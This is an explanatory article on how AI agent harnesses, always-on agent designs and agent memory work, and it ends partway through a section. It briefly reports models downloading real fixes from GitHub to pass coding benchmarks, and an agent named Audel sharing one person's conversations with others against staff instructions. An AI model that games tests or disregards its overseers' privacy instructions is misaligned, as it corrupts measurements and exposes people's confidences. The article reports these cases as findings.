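AutoGPT was expensive for what it did. GPT-4 had a context window of 8,000 tokens and cost $0.03 per thousand tokens of input and $0.06 per thousand of output. Xiao assumes that every step fills the window, with 6,400 tokens of input and 1,600 of output, so a step costs $0.288 and a small task of 50 steps costs $14.40. That assumption makes this a high estimate. AutoGPT also couldn't save a successful sequence of steps for reuse, so someone who paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe would pay the same again for a Thanksgiving one.

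It also got stuck, and some users reported that it was still repeating the same steps after running all night. Xiao blames the program's small set of commands and GPT-4's weakness at breaking problems down into them. The short context window probably made this worse. Once a few web pages had filled it, the program had to retrieve earlier steps from a database. If the search missed the record of a failed attempt, nothing in the prompt would discourage the model from repeating it.

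Zvi described agents that got distracted and left work half-finished. This is a natural risk of the task queue, because the queue keeps growing if each finished task adds more than one new task on average. He found some favourable reports, mainly about market research, but most described things GPT-4 could do without the loop. He thought the looping would be "easy enough to fix".

### What changed by 2026

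The biggest change is probably in training. GPT-4 had learned mainly to predict and write text, and AutoGPT used it to run a long project. Yao and colleagues had already found that training on the task itself could make up for a model's smaller size. After training on only 3,000 successful runs, a PaLM model with 8 billion parameters performed better using ReAct than the 62-billion version did with any of their prompts. They suggested adding reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers strengthen the behavior that led to success.

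Wooldridge and colleagues describe how developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for correct answers to mathematical and logical puzzles. The same method works on a whole run of tool calls. In a simple version, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights θ after each one:

θ ← θ + α (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ; θ)

Here π(aₜ | cₜ; θ) is the probability that the model gave to the action it took at step *t*, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. *R* is the attempt's score, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, *b* is the average score over all the attempts, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The update makes every action in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above average, and less likely if it scored below. If the model tends to succeed when it opens the invoice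 after a failed search, it becomes more likely to do so again. The method is crude because it gives a pointless step in a successful attempt as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it trains its models to write private reasoning before they reply or call a tool, with their earlier reasoning still in the context. A model may come to depend on the setup it was trained with. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which models trained on runs from one harness lost up to 29 percentage points when moved to another.

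Models also reason for longer. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for OpenAI's newest model at several levels of reasoning effort. In the benchmark's standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. (It scored 35.2% with the reasoning setting at "none", so more isn't always better.)

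Context windows have also grown. Beam AI, a company that sells agents, says Astra's holds 1.05 million tokens, about 130 times as many as AutoGPT's. Harnesses now manage that space better, for example through compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary.

### Two scores for the same model

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, also tested Astra in a harness that it calls the Provider Adapter. The results were very different:

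| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

In the standard harness, Astra takes notes during a game and chooses which ones to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning between calls and compacts the history when it gets long. The adapter gives Astra no information about the games.

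OpenAI had studied an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find out why this matters so much. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

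The gain from the better model was even larger. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Of the 92-point difference, 55 points remain when both models use the standard harness. The other 37 come from moving Astra to the Provider Adapter, at a slightly different effort setting.

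ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to what developers could build with an existing model, since nobody building a product would choose to discard the model's reasoning. The benchmark is still narrow because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that a near-perfect score makes Astra an AGI.

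The boundary between model and harness can also be unclear, because a model can write tools that developers would normally count as part of the harness. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened.

### How much the harness matters for coding

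Comparisons on coding tasks seem to contradict each other. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases where the harness made a large difference. On one public leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in a harness designed for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively.

Liu and Han suspected that some of the reported differences were chance, because most studies run each combination of model and harness only once. They ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks they took from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, and no harness was consistently best.

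The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 tasks in every harness, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model, solved between 10 and 15. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a similar result over time, with the score in one simple harness rising from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. This is evidence against the strong reading of the engineering claim, at least for coding, because much of the progress came from new models.

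Both the large gaps and the small ones make sense if a bad harness can lower scores a lot but good harnesses perform about equally well. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In their own tests, one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one of the Qwen models, apparently because it didn't continue replies that hit the length limit. The same harness led another by 14 points with a DeepSeek model, so the best choice depends on the model. Permissions matter as well. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts, so Liu and Han threw those runs out and cut off the network.

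Harnesses differ much more in how many tokens they use than in how often they succeed. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of at most 8 points in success but up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the median failed run writes 1.6 to 2 times as much as the median successful one, because agents that fail tend to keep going. AutoGPT's users saw a similar pattern, and a persistent agent with no step limit could run up a large bill this way.

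The simple loop still works well with recent models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares commercial harnesses with METR's plainer ones, one of which is a basic ReAct loop. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the model, Anthropic's Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, about what you would expect if the two were equally good. With GPT-5, Codex didn't clearly beat METR's other harness either. METR adds that people mostly use the commercial products interactively, while its tasks have no human to consult. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more "if you want". Still, if a loop from 2022 works about as well as a commercial product when given a model from late 2025, AutoGPT's troubles probably came more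 from GPT-4 and its small context window than from the idea of a loop.

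## How an agent acts when nobody has prompted it

The basic agent loop starts with a user's request and ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. For an agent to act unprompted, something other than the user has to start the loop. According to Anthropic's guide to always-on agents, they use the same loop as other agents but differ in five parts around it: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

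Programmers have used queues and timers for decades, so the parts are mostly old. Anthropic credits recent models for the new interest in them. The models have become better at understanding what a user wants and knowing when to check in, and they cost less to run. The savings are largest on long tasks. Moving from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of each solved task by 78% on one benchmark of long coding jobs, while the saving on ordinary work was 40%.

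### The event inbox

An event is anything that should start a run, such as an email from the tea supplier, a sale on the shop's website or the evening timer. Anthropic warns that if each source calls the agent directly, events that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event.

Suppose the evening timer goes off just as the website reports a large sale. Two runs start, and each reads the stock table, finds that Earl Grey is low and orders 24 caddies. Or suppose the server restarts while the supplier's email about a delay is coming in. No run ever deals with the email, and nothing in the agent's records shows that it's missing.

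An inbox prevents both failures by separating the arrival of an event from the work it causes. Anthropic's simplest version has a durable list of events (usually a database table), a handler that adds events to the list, and a worker that reads from it. The inbox also tracks the status of each event and can discard duplicates. A worker that takes one event at a time might look like this:

```
repeat forever:
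    event = oldest waiting event in the inbox (if none, wait)
    mark event "in progress"
    context = instructions + saved notes + event
    run the agent loop
    save notes and queue any messages for people
    mark event "done"
```

The timer and the sale now trigger two runs, one after the other, and the second run reads the first one's order in the notes. After a crash, the worker finds an event still marked "in progress" and retries it. Only the worker is always on, and it's ordinary software that uses no tokens while it waits. The model runs only in the middle of the loop, and a small shop gets few events, so the agent is idle most of the time.

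A retry will order the tea again if the crash came after the agent placed the order but before the worker marked the event "done". The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label sent with a request so that the receiving software can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Cloudflare offers such keys for jobs that begin with a webhook, an automatic message from one program to another, because senders may deliver the same webhook more than once. The remedy works only if the receiver checks the key, so a supplier who takes orders by email may well fill both orders and send 48 caddies.

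### Timers and heartbeats

A timer adds an event to the inbox at a set time. Cloudflare's running example is an agent that manages a project for weeks or months. It checks deadlines at nine every morning and updates its record of progress every 30 minutes. It also wakes for web requests, emails, calls from other agents, and team members who open its dashboard.

Commercial products offer similar triggers. According to HatchWorks, Routines, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, can start on a schedule, when another program calls it, or after an event on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, OpenAI's version can act once, repeat an action on a schedule or after an event, or watch for changes over time.

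A heartbeat is a timer that regularly prompts an agent to look over a checklist and decide whether anything needs doing. This instruction is more open-ended than a normal timer's, which might be to send the weekly stock report. Usually nothing needs doing, and the run ends after a call or two. OpenClaw has a heartbeat, so its agents can start work without a message from anyone.

If the interval between wake-ups is too long, the agent notices problems late, and if it's too short, the agent wastes money checking when nothing has happened. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on OpenClaw and at first woke one of them every five minutes. It woke dozens of times a night, at a few cents each time, and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

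### What survives while the agent sleeps

Cloudflare calls its agents "durable identities, not always-on processes". Each agent has a permanent name and a small database, and any event addressed to that name wakes it. After about two minutes without activity, the platform removes the agent from the server's memory. Its database survives, including its schedule, but ordinary variables, unfinished web requests and timers held in memory are lost.

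A developer who is used to software that stays running might write "wait three days, then check the delivery" as an ordinary timer in memory. That timer disappears when the agent goes to sleep, so the agent never checks the delivery. The developer has to store the scheduled check in the database, where the platform can find it and wake the agent.

An agent's work in progress also needs to be saved, because a crash or a software update can stop the agent at any moment. Cloudflare lets a task save checkpoints, for example after gathering its materials and after doing the main work, so that the agent can continue from the last one when it restarts. For jobs that take hours or days, Cloudflare recommends that the agent start the job, go to sleep and wake when the result arrives. Keeping a model's notes safe is easier than deciding what it should write in them so that a later run can use them.

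### Permissions and the outbox

An agent that works while nobody is watching needs limits on what it may do. The harness can check each tool call the model requests against these limits before running it, then run the call, refuse it, or hold it until a person answers. The shop's agent might be allowed to read the stock table freely and place orders up to $200, but have to ask about anything larger. This check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it can still fail if the agent has another route to the same result, such as an email account it can use to write to the supplier.

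Permissions can also depend on how a run began. According to *Quantized AI 26/09* (Hahnekamp, 2026), during background research OpenAI's Dots can only read from connected services, and they need permission or approval for further actions. This seems sensible, since a mistaken search does much less harm than a mistaken order.

Approvals work well for an agent that sleeps between runs. It saves the proposed order, asks the owner to approve it and ends the run. The owner's reply arrives in the inbox as a new event, perhaps the next morning, and the agent picks up the saved order. But approvals take up the owner's time, and an owner who gets 20 requests a day may stop reading them.

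The outbox is a stored list of the messages the agent sends to people. The agent adds a message to the list, and a separate program delivers it and records the delivery, so a crash can't lose it. The harness can also hold non-urgent messages until morning or combine several into one. That helps with Dias Ferreira's example of an assistant that interrupts its user separately for each of three alerts, but the model still has to judge which messages are urgent.

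### Noticing what nobody connected

An event-driven agent can react only to messages in its inbox or items on its checklist. If a shop's tea supplier announces on its website that it will close for August, and nobody has told the agent to check the site, the shop will run out of tea even though every part of the system worked correctly.

*Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Pera that addresses this gap. It distinguishes two kinds of work. An episodic task produces a particular result for the user, such as an order for 24 caddies. A lifecycle task maintains something that future tasks depend on, such as the rule that says when to reorder. The distinction doesn't depend on who starts the task. If the owner says "order some Earl Grey, and from now on allow 14 days for delivery", the first half is an episodic task and the second half is a lifecycle task.

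In Pera, a perception component looks for signs that the agent may need to change how it works in future. These can come from outside, such as a new notice on the supplier's site, or from the agent's own records, such as a run of failed orders. A control component judges what the signs mean and creates lifecycle tasks. One failed order may be bad luck, but repeated failures after the supplier redesigned its website suggest that the agent's ordering procedure is out of date.

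The agent can't watch everything, so it uses what it has learned to decide where to look next. Dou and colleagues take this idea, active perception, partly from 1990s work on Guardian, a patient-monitoring system that changed which data it inspected as the patient's condition changed. The shop's agent might start checking the supplier's website every day after two late deliveries and go back to once a month when deliveries improve.

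Pera is a conceptual framework that Dou and colleagues use mainly to organise earlier research, so it isn't evidence that agents with a perception component do better work. It also needs a rule for how often the agent looks. Each look uses tokens, so setting that rule involves the same compromise as setting the heartbeat interval.

### Headlong, an agent that keeps thinking

The Laude Institute and MIT released Headlong, an experiment with the opposite approach, as open-source software in August 2026. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) describes the software as an endless loop that prompts a language model to "choose the next thought given your past thoughts". A thought can be inner monologue or can trigger an action, which the model takes by writing commands for the computer to run.

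Everything goes into a single stream of text. A message from a person doesn't open a new session, but appears in the stream as an observation among the agent's own thoughts, and the model decides whether and when to reply. One run works as follows:

1. A new entry in the stream wakes the loop.
2. The harness turns the stream so far into a prompt, and the model writes a response.
3. If the response contains commands, the computer runs them, and the model sees the output and responds again.
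4. When the model has no more commands or marks its answer as final, the run ends.
5. Before stopping, the run schedules the next wake-up, which will appear in the stream as a new entry.

A continuously thinking agent has nearly the same code as an event-driven agent that ends every run by putting an event in its own inbox, but it behaves quite differently and costs a lot more.

Laude Institute's launch post also claims that the agent is "never asleep". According to the README for *Headlong*, however, the agent's thinking slows exponentially when nobody is talking to it and recovers when a message arrives. The README doesn't give the exact rate. If the gap between thoughts started at 30 seconds and doubled after each one, the agent would have about ten thoughts in a quiet eight-hour night, compared with 960 at a steady rate of one every 30 seconds. The last gap would be more than four hours.

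The institute's staff shared one Headlong agent, named Audel, for several weeks. On its first day, Audel sent a team member an audit of their eight stale branches (separate lines of work on a program's code) and corrected its count ten minutes later. Another time, it reviewed two colleagues' unfinished code without being asked and found that one of them had written a particular model's name into the program instead of making it a setting. Audel also works on its own copy of the Headlong software, and the developers have accepted more than 50 of its changes into the main version.

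When someone asks Audel what it has been doing with another person, it will often tell them, even though the staff have asked it not to. The single stream makes this likely, because every conversation draws on the same text and only the model's judgement keeps it from telling one person another's secrets. A harness with separate sessions could enforce privacy by leaving the secret out of the prompt. The developers haven't studied what Audel does when two people give it conflicting instructions.

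These are anecdotes about one agent, told by the people who made it. They show that an agent can find useful work that nobody assigned, but not how often it does, or how many of its messages wasted somebody's time. An event-driven agent might have caught the same coding mistake if a developer had set it to run whenever a colleague saved new code. But somebody would have had to think of that trigger beforehand, which is the best argument for Headlong's design.

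### What agents do without a task

A continuously thinking agent will often have nothing it needs to do. Three experiments give some idea of how a model fills the time.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time in a continuous version of the ReAct loop. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, 18 runs in total. An agent's final response in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. The agents could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who gave minimal replies. Their prompt included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want."

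The runs fell into three groups. In seven, the agent gave itself a project. In one of these, an agent using OpenAI's o3 started with the behaviour of ant colonies, worked out a new search algorithm based on "negative pheromones", and wrote a simulation to test it. It couldn't run the code, but found four bugs by reading it. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. In one of these, an agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

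The choice depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 made projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs. Only Grok 4 appeared in all three groups. Szeider ran the models with very little randomness in their word choice, which may explain some of the consistency, though Grok varied even with randomness set to zero.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. That's mildly reassuring, but the runs were short and the agents had few ways to misbehave. They also had something of a task, since the prompt described them as designed for "continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore. Szeider thinks the patterns most likely come from the models' training data, and doesn't claim that the agents are conscious.

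*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) tested a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The agent could read and write files, including its own source code, and set itself a new task in each run. It solved its own tasks very well but chose them badly. Over several runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and more than one checker for square numbers, all of which are common programming exercises in training data.

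Some of the repetition came from poor record-keeping. The agent sometimes didn't save that it had finished a task, or saved the result without the task, and then set itself the same task again. It did better when the researchers told it to record the task, the action and the outcome together. When a user asked for more original tasks, the agent complied in the next run, but the improvement didn't last because it hadn't saved the request. The study is qualitative and doesn't give the number of runs. Larger models may well choose better tasks. Nachkov and colleagues point out that developers have probably never trained such models to come up with tasks, and think this could be done.

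OpenLife is the longest and least controlled of the three experiments. Masumori and colleagues ran six agents for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and one local model. The agents could use the internet and take payments. Each call to a model used up some of an agent's budget, and the agent would stop if its budget ran out. This was meant to make the agents earn enough to keep going.

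The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before its money ran out. From May 9 the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had compiled. The agents were busy, and one composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Their low earnings partly reflect the barriers that websites put up against bots, such as sign-up forms, phone verification and bot tests.

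The share of the agents' Discord messages that were spontaneous, meaning that nobody had written to them in the previous 15 minutes, rose steeply during the experiment. But in late April the researchers had removed an instruction that began "You have no independent goals", stopped telling the agents to stay silent when idle, and started describing them as artificial life. These changes would likely make the agents talk more, and Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the changes from the agents' own development.

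Masumori and colleagues also noticed that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is much weaker at finding problems worth solving. That fits the repetitive tasks in the Qwen experiment. It matters less for the prediction, which concerns goals that people specify. But even an agent with a specified goal has to decide what to do when the goal requires nothing, and these experiments suggest that a model will fall back on habits from its training. If left running overnight in the tea shop, GPT-5 would probably start a project about tea, and Claude Opus 4.1 might consider whether a shop is still the same shop after replacing all its stock.

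### The products of 2026

Most companies chose the event-driven design. According to Hahnekamp, OpenClaw made always-on agents widely known in early 2026. Large companies followed in the autumn. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic entered the market within about six weeks of each other. The table also draws on Expansión's *Las diferentes "razas" de agentes de IA* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*.

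| Product | Launch | What starts a run | Availability by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | Messages and a heartbeat | Open source |
| Muse (Meta) | September 8, 2026 | Messages and recurring tasks | United States and Canada |
| Dots (OpenAI) | September 29, 2026 | Messages and recurring tasks | Paying ChatGPT users, including in Europe |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | October 21, 2026 | Messages and a check every few hours | Waitlist for paying users in the United States |
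| Teammates (Perplexity) | Late 2026 | Messages and automations | Subscribers to a plan at $200 a month |

Google's Gemini Spark is another example. According to Shivam's *AI in 2026*, Muse has its own virtual machine and browser, and people can message it on WhatsApp. It can make purchases if its user authorises them.

Dots run on GPT-6 Astra and change quickly. In mid-October, Hahnekamp wrote that ChatGPT Pro subscribers in Europe couldn't use them yet. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to users of the $20-a-month Plus plan and extended them to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026) confirms the UK launch. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that Dots can now connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, up from about 4,000 at launch, and that a new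 activity view lets users see what the agent is doing and stop it.

Duet is the clearest example of an "always-on" agent that does not think continuously. Anthropic says it checks a user's accounts every few hours and can misjudge what is urgent. Checking that often is probably enough for a daily briefing, one of its main features. Perplexity's Teammates have a standing brief and rules for when to involve the user, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, expects organisations to eventually have hundreds of them for every employee. At that scale, even a cheap heartbeat would become a significant expense.

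OpenAI has also worked on something closer to Headlong. In August 2026, WIRED reported that the company was testing a "Persistent mode" for its coding agent Codex. According to Slashdot's summary, *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), the agent would create follow-up tasks for itself and keep working until somebody put it "to sleep". OpenAI hadn't released the feature then.

### What continuous thought costs

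Suppose a model charges $4 per million input tokens, and every call includes 30,000 tokens of instructions, notes and recent history. Ignoring output and any discounts, the daily bill depends only on how often the harness calls the model:

| Schedule | Calls a day | Input tokens a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run every evening, six calls each | 6 | 180,000 | $0.72 |
| One call every 30 minutes | 48 | 1.44 million | $5.76 |
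| Six calls every 30 minutes | 288 | 8.64 million | $34.56 |
| One call every 30 seconds | 2,880 | 86.4 million | $345.60 |

The continuous agent costs about $126,000 a year, 60 times as much as the agent that makes one call every half hour. Caching reduces the difference. Yan and colleagues found that the provider had cached 94.6% of their agent's input. If that held here and cached input cost a tenth of the normal price, the continuous agent's bill would fall from about $345 a day to about $51. The half-hourly agent might save nothing, because its cache could expire between calls. The continuous agent would then cost about nine times as much.

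Actual costs are similar. Headlong's developers report spending $1 to $2 an hour at their own settings, or $24 to $48 a day. A research team can afford that, and prices are falling, so cost alone doesn't rule out continuous thought. But it's worth paying for only if it produces something that a cheaper schedule wouldn't.

Thinking constantly doesn't make an agent react faster, because an event can wake a sleeping agent as soon as it arrives. It also adds very little when the agent's surroundings rarely change. If an agent runs a tea shop that sells six tins of Earl Grey a week and thinks every 30 seconds, it will have 3,360 thoughts for every tin sold. Almost all of them will start from the same facts as the one before.

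The case for continuous thought is stronger when thinking is itself the work, as in mathematics or experiment design, where each thought can build on the last without new information from outside. Even there, the same money could pay for a stronger model, several independent attempts, or more checking of the results. Dou and colleagues cite evidence that agents' progress often levels off during very long runs at a single task. Testing the strong reading of the prediction requires comparing continuous thinking with an equal amount of computation in separate runs, and none of the three experiments with untasked agents did this. Headlong's developers have chosen to slow their agent down when nobody is talking to it, which suggests that they don't think every idle thought is worth the money.

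## Memory between one run and the next

The model can't use a fact from an earlier call unless the harness includes it in the text it sends or the agent can fetch it from storage. An agent's memory therefore depends on what it saves and on what the harness later puts back into the context window.

Suppose the tea shop's supplier has always delivered on Tuesdays. On May 12 the supplier emails that its van will be in the area on Fridays from June 1. The agent has to save this, find it weeks later, recognise that it replaces the old delivery day, and plan accordingly. It can fail at any of these steps.

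### How quickly a context window fills

A million-token window sounds enormous, but a busy agent can fill one in an afternoon. The rates in this table are assumptions, chosen to give a rough idea:

| Kind of work | Text added | Time to fill a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading long web pages | 10,000 tokens every 30 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Using tools with short results | 2,000 tokens every 30 seconds | About four hours |
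| Thinking without tools | 50 tokens a second | About five and a half hours |
| The tea shop's evening run | 5,000 tokens a night | 200 nights |

The shop's agent could go more than six months before it ran out of room. But an agent that thought continuously at 50 tokens a second would write about 130 million tokens in 30 days, and it could fit less than 1% of them in its context window at once. Its ability to reason toward one goal for a month would depend heavily on how it handled the rest.

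A bigger window also doesn't guarantee a better memory, because models don't use everything in a full window equally well. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works related to lasting memory in agents, reviews the evidence. Models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. When Leng and colleagues tested 20 models in 2024, only a few stayed accurate beyond 64,000 tokens. On BEAM, a 2025 benchmark with 100 long conversations and 2,000 questions, even models with million-token windows did worse on very long histories. The models of late 2026 may well do better.

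### Compaction

In compaction, the harness has the model summarise the transcript when it approaches the limit. The next call includes the original instructions, the summary and usually the last few messages. The summary is always in the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to search for anything.

A model writing a summary has to decide what matters before it knows what later steps will need. "The supplier announced a new delivery schedule" is a fair summary of the email, but it's useless for planning a delivery because it leaves out the dates. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on general tests of recall.

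The losses build up, because each new summary includes a summary of the previous one. If each compaction keeps a particular detail with probability *p*, the chance that the detail survives *n* compactions is *p*ⁿ. An agent that filled its window 130 times in a month would have a 27% chance of still knowing a detail that each summary kept with 99% probability. (This treats every compaction as an independent gamble. In practice, a detail that survives the first few summaries is probably one the model considers important.)

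One remedy is to store the original text as well as the summary. Ding and colleagues describe a 2025 design that keeps a short index of key events in view and saves every page of the raw history. The agent can then look up the supplier's exact words, but it still has to detect that the summary left something out.

### What the model worked out but didn't write down

Compaction also loses the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes each token. They represent the model's interpretation of the text so far, which can include patterns it has never put into words. After the model reads 300 emails from the supplier, its activations might reflect that deliveries run late before public holidays, even though nobody states this in the emails.

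As long as the harness keeps the full transcript, it can rebuild the activations, just as it can rebuild a lost cache. After compaction, the model can compute new activations only from the summary. If nobody wrote down the pattern about public holidays, the agent will have to discover it again.

A model also can't keep a secret decision between calls unless it writes the decision somewhere. If the owner asks the agent to pick a day for a surprise stock check, and the agent replies "done" without recording a day, no day has been set. Akinrele and colleagues call this the latent state persistence gap, because the missing information would have been in the model's internal, or latent, state.

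Some researchers have tried to move reasoning out of text. In Coconut, the model feeds its final activations back in as its next input instead of first turning them into a word. This can carry more information from one step to the next than a single word does. But Akinrele and colleagues point out that most methods of this kind work only within one sequence and keep nothing across interactions. Coconut has this limit too, so it doesn't give a model memory between runs.

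For now, agents mostly remember through text, but a developer could save the activations themselves, and Ding and colleagues describe early attempts. ElasticMem retrieves latent memories taken from the model's hidden state. Another system compresses the entire history into a fixed-size memory, but nobody can remove an observation once the system has mixed it in. Neither the shop's owner nor a different model could interpret saved activations.

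### Notes and progress files

An agent can write notes to a file as it works or at the end of a run. The harness loads the file at the start of the next run. If the file is short, it can be loaded whole, so the agent doesn't need to search it. A person can read and correct the notes, and they remain usable when the model is changed.

The agent has to write down the right things, though. The small Qwen agent kept setting itself the same programming exercises partly because it had not recorded which ones it had finished. Notes also pile up. After a year, the shop's file might have "deliveries on Tuesdays" on line 12 and "van comes Fridays from June" on line 340, with nothing to show that the second replaces the first.

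Even a clear note in the prompt may not change what the agent does. Ding and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which agents recalled a user's earlier correction but still violated it most of the time. Zhou and colleagues turned corrections into rules and made the agent pass a check against them before it could finish. In the shop, the ordering tool could reject any plan with a Tuesday delivery. ProjectMem, a memory system for coding agents, keeps a log of past attempts, and ordinary software warns the agent when it's about to repeat a fix that has already failed. Both designs are useful because they don't rely on the model to use the right note at the right time.

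### Searching by similarity

When the notes no longer fit in the prompt, the harness has to select some of them. The usual method is to convert each note into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and save it in a database. Later the harness converts the current question *q* in the same way and measures how closely it matches each note *m*:

similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

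Each note's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The harness puts the few highest-scoring notes, often five, into the prompt.

The method works well for finding notes about a subject, even if they use different words from the question. But the formula doesn't account for whether a note is still true, so if the owner asks "What day does the tea come?", the Tuesday note and the Friday note both match very well.

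### Structured records

A structured record has separate fields for the subject, the value, the dates when the value applies and the source:

```
tea supplier | delivery day | Tuesday | until May 31 | invoices
tea supplier | delivery day | Friday  | from June 1  | email of May 12
```

The harness can now look up the delivery day for a particular date. Engram, one of the systems that Ding and colleagues describe, records both when a fact holds and when the system received it. Here the two times differ, because the agent receives notice of the change almost three weeks before it takes effect. If it replaced "Tuesday" with "Friday" on May 12, it would have the wrong day for the rest of May's deliveries. Engram also marks old facts as invalid instead of deleting them, so the agent can look up which facts it had on record when it placed an earlier order.

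A language model usually still has to fill in the fields, and it can misread the email. Some useful information also doesn't fit any field, such as the driver's habit of leaving boxes with the bakery next door.

### Paging

MemGPT (2023) borrowed an idea from operating systems, which move data between a small, fast memory and a large, slow disk. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory. The model uses tools to save text to outside storage, edit it and bring it back when needed, so it can work with far more text than fits in the window.

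Deciding what to move is difficult. Ding and colleagues say that MemGPT had no principled rule beyond how recent the material was and how much room was left. An agent also needs a reason to search its storage. If the Friday email is in storage and "deliveries on Tuesdays" is in the window, the agent already has an answer and may never search for another. MemGPT is now mainly of historical interest as an early example of an agent that manages its own memory through tool calls, a design that has become common.

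### Finding the delivery day again

An agent that has saved the Friday note correctly may still find the old version when it searches. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for. Murshed put both versions of each fact into a database, asked for the current one, and reported results for 468 of the facts.

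Plain similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions and the current one for 46%, which is close to chance. Taking the two closest matches and putting the newer one first raised the share of current answers to 92.5%.

This fix can fail when an agent reads several notes before it answers, as agents usually do. When Murshed gave the top five statements to a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, the fix lowered its accuracy from 56% to 33%. The old version was still on the list, and the model couldn't distinguish it from the new one. When the list was reversed, the fix raised accuracy instead, so the model apparently relied more on whatever came later. The fix also raised the accuracy of a second model, GLM-4.6, from 61% to 68%.

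Murshed then compared two memories that always put the same correct statement first, one that kept the old versions and one that overwrote them. Qwen answered 33% of the questions correctly with the old versions present and 98% without them, so the old versions caused the whole difference.

Showing the year next to each statement brought both memories to 98%. This takes very little effort, so any agent that saves notes should probably date them. However, Murshed's facts arrive in order and take effect when they arrive. The supplier's email, by contrast, came before the change, and an owner might forward last year's delivery schedule in July, so that the most recent message contains outdated information.

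### Replacing the old note

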